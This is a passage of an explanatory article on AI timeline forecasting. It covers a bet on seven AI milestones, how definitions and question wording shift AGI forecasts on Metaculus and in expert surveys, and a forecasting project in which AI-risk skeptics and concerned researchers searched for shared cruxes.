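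### Seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu made the offer in response to a 2022 forum post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. EA is effective altruism, a movement seeking the most effective ways to do good. After reading a week of impressive AI papers, the post's author saw a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from "extremely dangerous levels of capability". The author soon withdrew the call for an alarm but stood by the estimate of when roughly human-level AI would arrive.

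Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the claim strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen before a deadline:

1. AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, including law and virology.
2. AI scores above 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator.
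3. AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.
4. AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by Christiano's criteria.
5. A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
6. A robot reliably washes dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, breaking none and taking less than 120% of a person's time.
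7. Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of January 1, 2026, and wanted 3:1 odds in their favor for January 1, 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

At 3:1 odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett wrote at the time that he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet. He and Helm-Burger could therefore both have thought that AI would probably pass at least two of the milestones by 2030.

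Even the 2026 version was riskier than it looks. If the seven milestones were independent and each had a 23% chance of happening, the probability of at most one happening would be 0.77⁷ + 7 × 0.23 × 0.77⁶, or about 50%. To want the bet at even odds, Barnett and Besiroglu had to think the milestones had less than a 23% chance on average, or expect them to arrive together or not at all.

Commenters objected that the odds didn't contradict the post. A person who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to accept a bet that is worth taking only if a related event is more than 75% likely. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the post's author should find them much more likely than 30%. He said he would be baffled by someone who thought AGI could be imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes and AI still did badly at mathematical word problems.

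The post's author imagined an AI with extremely good software engineering skills but an understanding of the physical world not much better than in 2022. In that scenario, only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely to be met, though the two mathematics milestones were also plausible. A bet that included dishes and cars therefore assumed an answer to a question the two sides disagreed about, whether AI has to handle the physical world before it becomes dangerous.

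The small number of takers is weak evidence of how sincerely people believed in short timelines. Helm-Burger had to risk $1,500 for almost eight years to gain $500, a return of less than 4% a year. One commenter pointed out that an index fund had a higher expected return, and that the winnings would be worth nothing to him if AI had killed everyone.

### What the thresholds measured

In June 2022 Google announced that its Minerva model had solved just over half the problems in MATH. Barnett downloaded the benchmark and looked through it for the first time. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a set of hard competition problems, and on a previous best score of only 6.9%. But many of the problems only required putting numbers into a formula, and the 6.9% came from GPT-2, a small, old model. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He changed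 his mind mainly about the benchmark, which was easier than he had believed, and much less about how strong language models had become at mathematics.

Barnett reviewed all seven milestones in a retrospective before conceding. He now estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems were routine. A model that solved all of those would still have to solve half of the rest to score 90%, so the threshold wasn't trivial, but it required much less mathematical insight than he had meant to test for.

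Barnett pointed out that each MMLU question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. A model that knows the answers to 73% of the questions and guesses the rest will score about 80%. A commenter thought Barnett was being too hard on himself, since ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%. The commenter seems right, because although guessing makes the threshold a little easier, 80% in every subject would still be a remarkable score for a person.

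The wording "every subject" also made this milestone harder in a way that neither side had noticed. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions from each subject and found errors in 57% of the virology questions. About 30% had a wrong answer marked as correct. A model that knew all the right answers would therefore score around 70% in virology and fail the condition. Leading models scored about 60% on the virology questions as marked and about 90% on those without errors.

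The APPS benchmark had the opposite fault. It judges a program by running it on test cases, and DeepMind's paper on its AlphaCode system had shown that incorrect programs could pass all the tests. Barnett had missed this. He also thought Christiano might have exaggerated how hard it is to win gold at the olympiad.

The computing milestone was a different kind of proxy, because it measured a lab's spending on computing rather than what its AI can do. Barnett had overlooked that the computing used to train the largest models was doubling about every six months. He calculated that he would easily lose this item if that continued for another three and a half years.

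He had wanted the Tesla standard to require roughly human-level driving, but he chose 100,000 miles without checking how far people drive. Most drivers cover much more than that in a lifetime, so he decided the bar was too low. But he counted as a major mistake any error that would grossly violate a traffic law if nobody intervened. A commenter suspected that most people also make risky blunders over such distances, so it isn't clear that an average driver would pass.

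The dishwashing prediction was the only one Barnett still thought was fundamentally right, but someone could satisfy its wording without building what he had in mind. One commenter imagined a huge machine with padded trays, an electromagnet for the cutlery and a wind tunnel for sorting dishes, which would put everything away without human-like dexterity.

### The concessions and the final count

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although it was not clear that AI had passed any of the seven milestones. One commenter said GPT-4 had met the MMLU condition because it averaged about 86%, and Barnett replied that nobody had shown it scoring 80% in every subject. Another thought that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might satisfy the billion-dollar condition, and Barnett explained that the condition concerned the cost of one training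 run. He said he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023.

They would have lost the 2026 bet anyway. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that a model called o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, and said the best models now did so well on MATH that it no longer distinguished between them. According to *HARP* (2024), a paper on a harder mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's figure covers a subset of 500 problems. A margin of almost five points over the bet's threshold is too large to be luck on that many problems. The olympiad gold in July 2025 was the second milestone, which was enough to decide the bet.

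| Milestone | Passed by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|
| MATH | Yes, in September 2024 |
| Olympiad gold | Yes, in July 2025 |
| MMLU | Doubtful as worded, although the best averages were above 90% |
| APPS | Unclear |
| Computing | Close, depending on the price per hour |
| Dishes | No |
| Tesla | No |

Before conceding, Barnett expected to lose unless something odd happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks he had chosen. That may have happened with APPS. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported the model's programming results on Codeforces contests and an informatics olympiad instead of APPS.

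The computing milestone was less certain than Barnett's retrospective suggested. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's figures, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1/2,000 of the number required. The run came much closer to meeting the alternative condition, a cost of $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, at around $2 an hour. It would have reached $1 billion at a little over $4 an hour, or slightly more after inflation. Barnett and Besiroglu's rules called for the lowest price at Google, Microsoft or Amazon, so the outcome could have depended on what those companies charged.

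Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) forecast a similar date in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* They found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, and forecast that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. They based that forecast on the cost of owning the hardware. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average.

Neither of the two physical milestones had been met in 2025, and no public result since then appears to have met either one. Both would be hard to judge. The robot's developers would have to report an error rate below 1% on at least ten dishes at a time, in natural settings and without programming the movements in advance. A commenter doubted that anyone would bother to run such a test even if the robot existed. The driving condition requires Tesla to publish an error rate that includes the mistakes human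 drivers prevented, so Waymo's driverless taxis cannot count. Barnett had thought the driving threshold too easy, but it was not met by the deadline.

### What losing settled

Barnett blamed his own forecasting as well as the benchmarks for the expected loss. On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction market about the 2026 version, he said that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones or extended the trends on them.

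His timelines had become shorter. In 2023 he explained that the change depended on what people meant by AGI. If it meant AI that could "score very highly on college exams", his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. If it meant AI that would "radically transform the human condition", his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The two newer medians are 22 years apart, a wider gap than in many disputes about when AGI will arrive.

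Most of this change did not come from the bet. After the Minerva result, Barnett said his median for AGI had come forward by only a few years. His median was already 2047 by December 2022, when he explained his reasons in *Updating my AI timelines*. ChatGPT had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were less of an obstacle for language models than he had believed. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, down from 20. None of these reasons concerned the milestones in the bet.

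One commenter thought Barnett should have changed his views much more. The commenter argued that the bet was meant to test the claim that AI was three to seven years from extreme danger, and that Barnett, having lost, should now accept the claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. He said he still saw many ways for very impressive software to exist long before it transformed people's lives, for example if regulation or war delayed its effects.

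His reply is convincing as far as the bet goes, because losing is strong evidence for short timelines only if people with long timelines should have expected to win. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that dangerous AI is near, and thinks Barnett had a 95% chance of losing if it is near and a 45% chance if it isn't. The loss should then raise the observer's 30% to about 48%. But Barnett came to believe the bet was bad even for someone with medium or long timelines. If he had an 80% chance of losing even if dangerous AI isn't near, the observer should end up at only 34%.

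Barnett made this point before he lost. When he accepted the bets in April 2022, he wrote that high benchmark scores were still very far from a large effect on the economy. He had chosen benchmarks because they were neutral between views of takeoff. A bet on growth would have been unfair to people who share Yudkowsky's doubt that the economy will give much warning, but Barnett assumed that they did expect high benchmark scores. Barnett expected high scores too, though later, so the choice that made the bet fair to both sides also made it a poor test of his main belief that the economic effects would take much longer.

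However, Barnett's reply to the commenter doesn't address the original claim. The post was about when AI would become extremely dangerous, while 2047 was his median for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or for an event of similar importance. He wrote that AI could well be "highly competent, general, and dangerous" long before then. A commenter on *Updating my AI timelines* made a related point, that rules against replacing workers with AI could hold back the economy without delaying a catastrophe. Barnett could have kept his 2047 median and still given a 30% probability to the post's claim, which covers the period until April 2029.

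After the Minerva result, one of the people betting against Barnett offered to replace MATH with something closer to what Barnett had thought it measured. Barnett was sympathetic but said he didn't know of any other good datasets. When pressed, he declined a second bet because he had made his first mistake through carelessness and didn't want to do the research needed to find a better test.

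## When will AGI arrive? How definitions and wording change the answer

Barnett's two dates for AGI were 22 years apart because he used two definitions. People who cite a date usually take it from a forecasting site or a survey of experts, where someone else has chosen the definition. Forecasts collected in 2026 had medians ranging from 2027 to 2050. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI. The rest comes from what each question counted as AGI and from wording details that even the question writers did not expect to matter.

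### Two kinds of general AI on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has the easier standard, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* has the harder one. Both require a single unified system, rather than several specialized programs joined together, to meet four conditions.

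| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% in every MMLU subject and 90% on average |
| Problem solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS with one attempt at each |
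| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from ordinary instructions |

A machine passes a Turing test if judges who converse with it can't tell it from a person. Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." In Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, MMLU is the exam and APPS is the programming benchmark.

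| Median forecast in | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| Summer 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| Late 2026 | | April 15, 2030 |

By summer 2026, about 1,800 people on Metaculus had forecast the easier question and 1,900 the harder one. The median dates were three years and two months apart. Many of the same people probably answered both questions, so most of that gap must come from the criteria. The gap had been five years and eight months in October 2025. It shrank because forecasters moved the harder question's median more than two and a half years earlier. The easier question's median moved later, to June 2028, at one point in 2026, then returned to about where it had started.

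The date for the weaker definition of AGI may have stopped moving because of one condition, the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that AI had met the other three conditions, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test.

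His count is a little generous. Metaculus's administrators have read the Loebner condition as requiring well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, whereas GPT-4.5 succeeded in five-minute chats with people who had no special expertise. He also named three different models, though current ones can surely handle both the SAT and the schemas. The Atari condition is less of a formality because it tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar from limited experience. But few developers have a commercial reason to spend 100 hours of play on a game from 1984.

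*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that uses a computer, describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57 appeared. That reading drops the requirement for a unified system, since GPT-3 couldn't play Atari games and Agent57 couldn't talk. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet No because of that requirement and the Atari game, but wouldn't bet more because the rules also called for agreement among "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

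The harder question has faults that had already come to light in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. Its MMLU condition has two parts. The best models meet the first by averaging more than 90%. The second requires 75% in every subject, and a system could probably reach that in virology only by reproducing some of the answer key's mistakes. The APPS condition, as before, can accept incorrect programs.

Progress in robotics has been fast but is hard to compare with what the robotics condition requires. Import AI (2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to get its models to operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of the tasks alone, and people working with it needed 181 minutes to finish them all. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one by itself in under ten minutes. The condition requires fitting together the small parts of a model car, which takes much more dexterity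 than directing a robot dog. The two-hour Turing test needs no new hardware, but someone has to organize it and convince Metaculus that the judges were good enough.

People often complain that others quote these forecasts by their titles and ignore the criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported the weak question's median, then 2036, as a forecast for the "first AGI", but it also listed the conditions and warned that meeting them was easier than being "fully human level intelligent". Anyone who hears only the date may think forecasters expect a machine that can do any human job.

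The title can also mislead people who see that the question is still open. They may conclude that AI isn't even "weakly general", but an open question only means that Metaculus has not accepted any single system as meeting all four of its conditions. The harder question may be no better as a test of generality. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a rigid system unable to develop new capabilities could satisfy it. Traders gave a 76% chance that the creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that satisfied it AGI. Only a handful of people had traded, so that number mostly shows that the creator was not alone in this worry.

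At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interpreted this as a claim about how people will look back on the moment, and called the model itself "proto-AGI". Two months later, the median forecast on Metaculus's harder question was still in 2030. Brockman and the forecasters do not necessarily disagree, because that question requires a robot to build a model car, and an AGI era could begin before one does.

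Forecasts with identical criteria can still report different dates. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question and has shown an expected date in 2036. Only 23 people had traded on it, so the difference may come from the crowd. But an expected date is an average, and a small probability of dates near 2100 makes an average later without moving the median. Metaculus's summer forecast was skewed in this way, with a quarter of the probability on dates before March 2028, less than three years before the median, and another quarter on dates after October 2036, almost six years after it.

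### Every task or every occupation

Writing a definition into the question doesn't remove the problem if a near-synonym would have produced a different answer. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the best-known example. In the fall of 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It assigned them at random to one of two questions about when machines would be able to replace human work:

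- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor** arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both groups were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury.

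| Combined forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, occupations should come first, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation. But the researchers' forecast for occupations was 69 years later than their forecast for tasks. Grace and colleagues were surprised and said they did not know what explained the gap. They noted that if the two descriptions refer to the same event, the wording caused the gap, though people can reasonably dispute how tasks relate to occupations.

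The surrounding questions and instructions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may well have led them to give a later date. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain some of the gap, but a disruption would have to be very likely and very long to explain all 69 years.

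In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay arguing for short timelines, one commenter offered two other explanations. The researchers may not have thought carefully, or they may have had in mind jobs for which people would strongly prefer a human. The instructions told respondents not to consider that preference, so the second explanation works only if many of them disregarded the instructions, which is possible.

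This is the reverse of a verbal dispute. If a respondent from each group argued about whether the date is 2047 or 2116 without using the words "task" and "occupation", both would describe machines that can do all human work, and they would still seem to disagree greatly. But AI Impacts had assigned respondents to the groups at random, so the two groups presumably held much the same views before they read the questions. A definition settles what has to happen, but not what people think about when they estimate how long it will take.

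AI Impacts collected those answers three years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. In April and May 2026, it asked them about AGI under a definition that combines occupations with tasks. To qualify, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

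A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". The heading omits that the forecast was about when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and that 2050 was the median date assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance.

For a single forecaster with these numbers, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional one. This is only an approximation, because the median answers may come from different people.

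A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top human" is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile, while "the vast majority of tasks" is looser than a high score in every occupation. Forecasters using these two definitions could reasonably give different dates.

The experts' date of 2050 is twenty years later than Metaculus's 2030, even though the experts' definition excludes physical work and the Metaculus question requires a robot. But the Metaculus system has to pass only four tests, while the experts' system has to beat strong professionals across all office work, and most of a panel has to agree that it does. The experts and the Metaculus crowd are also different people, so we can't tell from the two dates how much of the gap comes from the people and how much from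 the definitions.

### The share who will say "rapid"

LEAP had already encountered problems with a question about what its own members would say. In the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, the institute described three ways AI might look at the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the results that November.

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In some homes, robots can load a dishwasher slowly and with occasional help.
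- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Robots can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.
- **Rapid:** No human freelance programmer can outperform AI, which can also write a prizewinning novel and compress years of research into months or less. Robots repair the plumbing while they do the dishes.

The institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. Their average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. But the report as first released presented these percentages as probabilities, including a "23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

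Readers could easily confuse three questions here:

1. What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
2. What is the chance that more panelists will pick "rapid" than any other scenario?
3. What share of panelists will pick "rapid"?

Suppose Clara, an invented panelist, gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to pick "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She would therefore also give a 23% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most popular choice, because an option with 20% of the votes can't come first among three. If she also thought the panel as a whole had a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not progress was rapid, the second figure would rise to 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 28%.

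Clara's best answer for the share of panelists depends on how it will be scored. To minimize her expected squared error, she should give the mean, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. To minimize her expected absolute error, she should give the median, which is 20% because she thinks there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%. One critic reported that the institute used squared error, so Clara should answer 36%, although she gives rapid progress only a 23% chance.

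Panelists could have reached the published 23% with different beliefs about how likely rapid progress was. If someone expected the same 90% and 20% as Clara, and correctly reported a mean of 23%, they gave rapid progress a chance of only (23 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 4%. If they instead expected 60% of the panel to recognize rapid progress and 5% to see it where there was none, they gave it a chance of (23 − 5) / (60 − 5), or about 33%.

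The mean share equals the probability only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right in every outcome. One critic imagined someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology) by the end of 2030 and a 49% chance of almost no progress. That person's mean share is 51%, but their median is 100%, and it isn't obvious from the question which to report.

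Probably few panelists worked any of this out. The scenarios fill several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered as if the question were about the chance of each scenario. The reported average therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, in unknown proportions.

Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, some in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel. The institute changed its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The old version had already spread. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* described experts as "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress".

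The institute asked the question indirectly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has come true, which would leave no agreed fact for scoring a direct forecast of rapid progress. Instead, the institute can survey the panel in December 2030 and reward the people who predicted its answers well. This method, called intersubjective resolution, scores forecasts against a panel's later judgment. It makes a vague claim resolvable without using a benchmark as a proxy.

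Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that a panel's judgment deserves more trust than any one member's. He described a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid no matter what happens. Bob can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say, and researchers can reward him for accuracy, which is a good reason to ask him about the panel. But a 50% forecast that the panel will call progress rapid could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random.

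The critic who worked through the scoring suggested asking directly for the chance of rapid progress, then adding a question about the panel that the institute could score. This seems better than either question alone, though the direct question would still not reward accuracy. Karger also replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this question had little effect on them. The critic accepted that. For example, a confusing question about scenarios does not make a forecast of AI's electricity use less reliable.

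### Was "slow" slow?

Panelists and readers also disagreed about what the scenarios described. The report's first release explained the slow scenario as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels". One critic thought the scenario described AGI or something close to it, and gave it less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. A co-author replied that other people would see it as barely an improvement on existing AI, and that some respondents thought it had already happened. A grantmaker who had recommended funding for the institute thought most of the scenario's items were close to what AI could do in 2025.

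All of them had read the same text, but they disagreed partly about what AI could already do. The institute had tried to prevent this by counting AI as having a capability only if it could perform about as reliably as a professional and cost no more than the professional's salary. This standard still leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For example, the slow scenario has AI performing on par with a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. A person may consider that already achieved if they think of typical tasks, such as drafting emails, but won't if they think of every task an assistant could receive and count the failures.

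The household robots raised a more substantial doubt, because in late 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, later than the scenario's deadline. The Metaculus criteria are more detailed, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it is odd for the least ambitious of three scenarios to include something that forecasters on a site known for short AI timelines did not expect by the deadline.

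The phrase "best matching" allowed people to choose a scenario without expecting it to come true. Someone who expected no progress had to choose "slow", because no option described less progress. Someone could also choose "rapid" while doubting that AI would write a prizewinning novel, if the moderate scenario fitted even worse. The same author agreed that the report should have kept the phrase when presenting the results. He defended the short list of options because longer surveys produce more careless answers, and pointed to other questions in the survey that covered a wider range of outcomes.

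Two panelists who both pick "slow" may therefore agree only verbally, in Chalmers's sense. One may expect AI to stay as it is, while the other expects it to become a competent assistant in most homes and offices. The options may also have influenced their answers, since people who see a demanding scenario labeled "slow" may take the label as a hint about what well-informed people expect. To measure that effect, the institute would have to give some panelists a different set of scenarios.

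Uneven progress may make it harder for the 2030 panel to choose a scenario. In July 2026 Import AI reported that AI had completed programming tasks that would take a person a week. That comes close to the moderate scenario's condition for software, although the condition requires AI to do "almost all" jobs of up to five days, not just some. If household robots still need help with the dishwasher in 2030, panelists will have to decide how to weigh robotics against software, because the institute told them to choose the scenario that fits best "in sum" without giving any weights.

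The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to use scenarios of AI progress in its surveys. In May and June 2026, it asked panelists to forecast various harms assuming particular scenarios, to estimate how much risk rapid progress adds (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). These forecasts are comparable only if panelists imagine roughly the same world when they read a scenario.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

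The largest effect of wording in this area came from how a question asked for a probability, not from a definition. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100. When they answered in percent, the median was 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

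"Extinction" meant the same thing in both versions. Most people have probably never worked out a probability for it, so they look for a number that seems reasonable on the scale they are given. 5% looks small on a scale from 0 to 100, and one in 15 million looks like an ordinary way to say "very unlikely" next to the odds of a lightning strike. Neither median is clearly the public's real belief. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

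Question wording affects experts' forecasts too. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, and others for the chance that machines would do so by a given year. The researchers who were given fixed years tended to give answers that implied later dates. Answers in both formats are points on the same probability curve, so a person with settled beliefs would answer both consistently.

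Measuring the disagreement that remains requires giving both sides the same answer format as well as the same criteria. If an optimist answered in the form "1 in X" and a pessimist gave a percentage, their numbers could differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands even if they had the same vague impression of the risk. This matters most for rare events and distant dates, where people have little experience to check their numbers against.

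LEAP avoids the problem for most of its questions by giving every expert the same text, background data and answer format. This lets Murphy and colleagues estimate how much experts disagree under those conditions. For numerical questions, each expert gives a median and a range. Across all such questions, the average uncertainty within each expert's own forecast made up 49% of the total variation, and the spread between experts' forecasts made up the other 51%.

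Expert forecasts of the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 are a typical example. The median expert said 18%, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Some of that spread may still come from experts interpreting "assist" differently. The institute dropped another question, about students' use of AI, because so many people had misunderstood it. But wording alone can't easily explain a threefold difference on a question with written criteria and a published source.

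## Superforecasters and AI risk experts look for shared cruxes

Two groups can answer the same precise question and still give probabilities more than a hundred times apart. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. It asked them to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. The participants and the institute suggested about 250. Resolving one of the best would close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

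### An earlier attempt at persuasion

The institute had already brought superforecasters together with experts on various threats in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants had an incentive to share convincing arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's views much, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the 2023 project.

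The two groups often agreed about AI in the near term, and both underestimated it. The median expert predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035. It happened in 2025. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry in the You On AI Field Guide, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because a person can expect very capable AI and still doubt that it will kill everyone.

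Some readers blamed the tournament's design for participants' failure to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other topics. The institute designed the 2023 project partly to test this explanation.

### Eight weeks of argument

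The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, whom the institute expected to put the chance above 10%. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

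Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI. This was defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Because the groups shared this definition from the start, most of their disagreement was presumably the kind that remains after a claim is made resolvable.

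| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five points, a fifth of its original size, but the discussions explain only part of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the growing interest of governments and the public in AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The definition excludes those futures, so that person may have been just as afraid of AI as before.

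Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments or did not understand them.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters beyond AI, such as which kinds of evidence to trust.

The researchers found little evidence that a lack of engagement explained the disagreement. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarize the other's views. At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics think killing everyone is very hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Skeptics correctly reported that concerned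 people think AI is improving fast and that making it share human goals is a hard technical problem.

The match was imperfect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case omitted that group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics, and some people on both sides complained of being misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since a person can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

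When opponents work together on research, their beliefs also often change little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars could argue about new studies, whereas the institute's participants mostly had each other's arguments and will have to wait until 2030 for most of the results.

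### Measuring a crux

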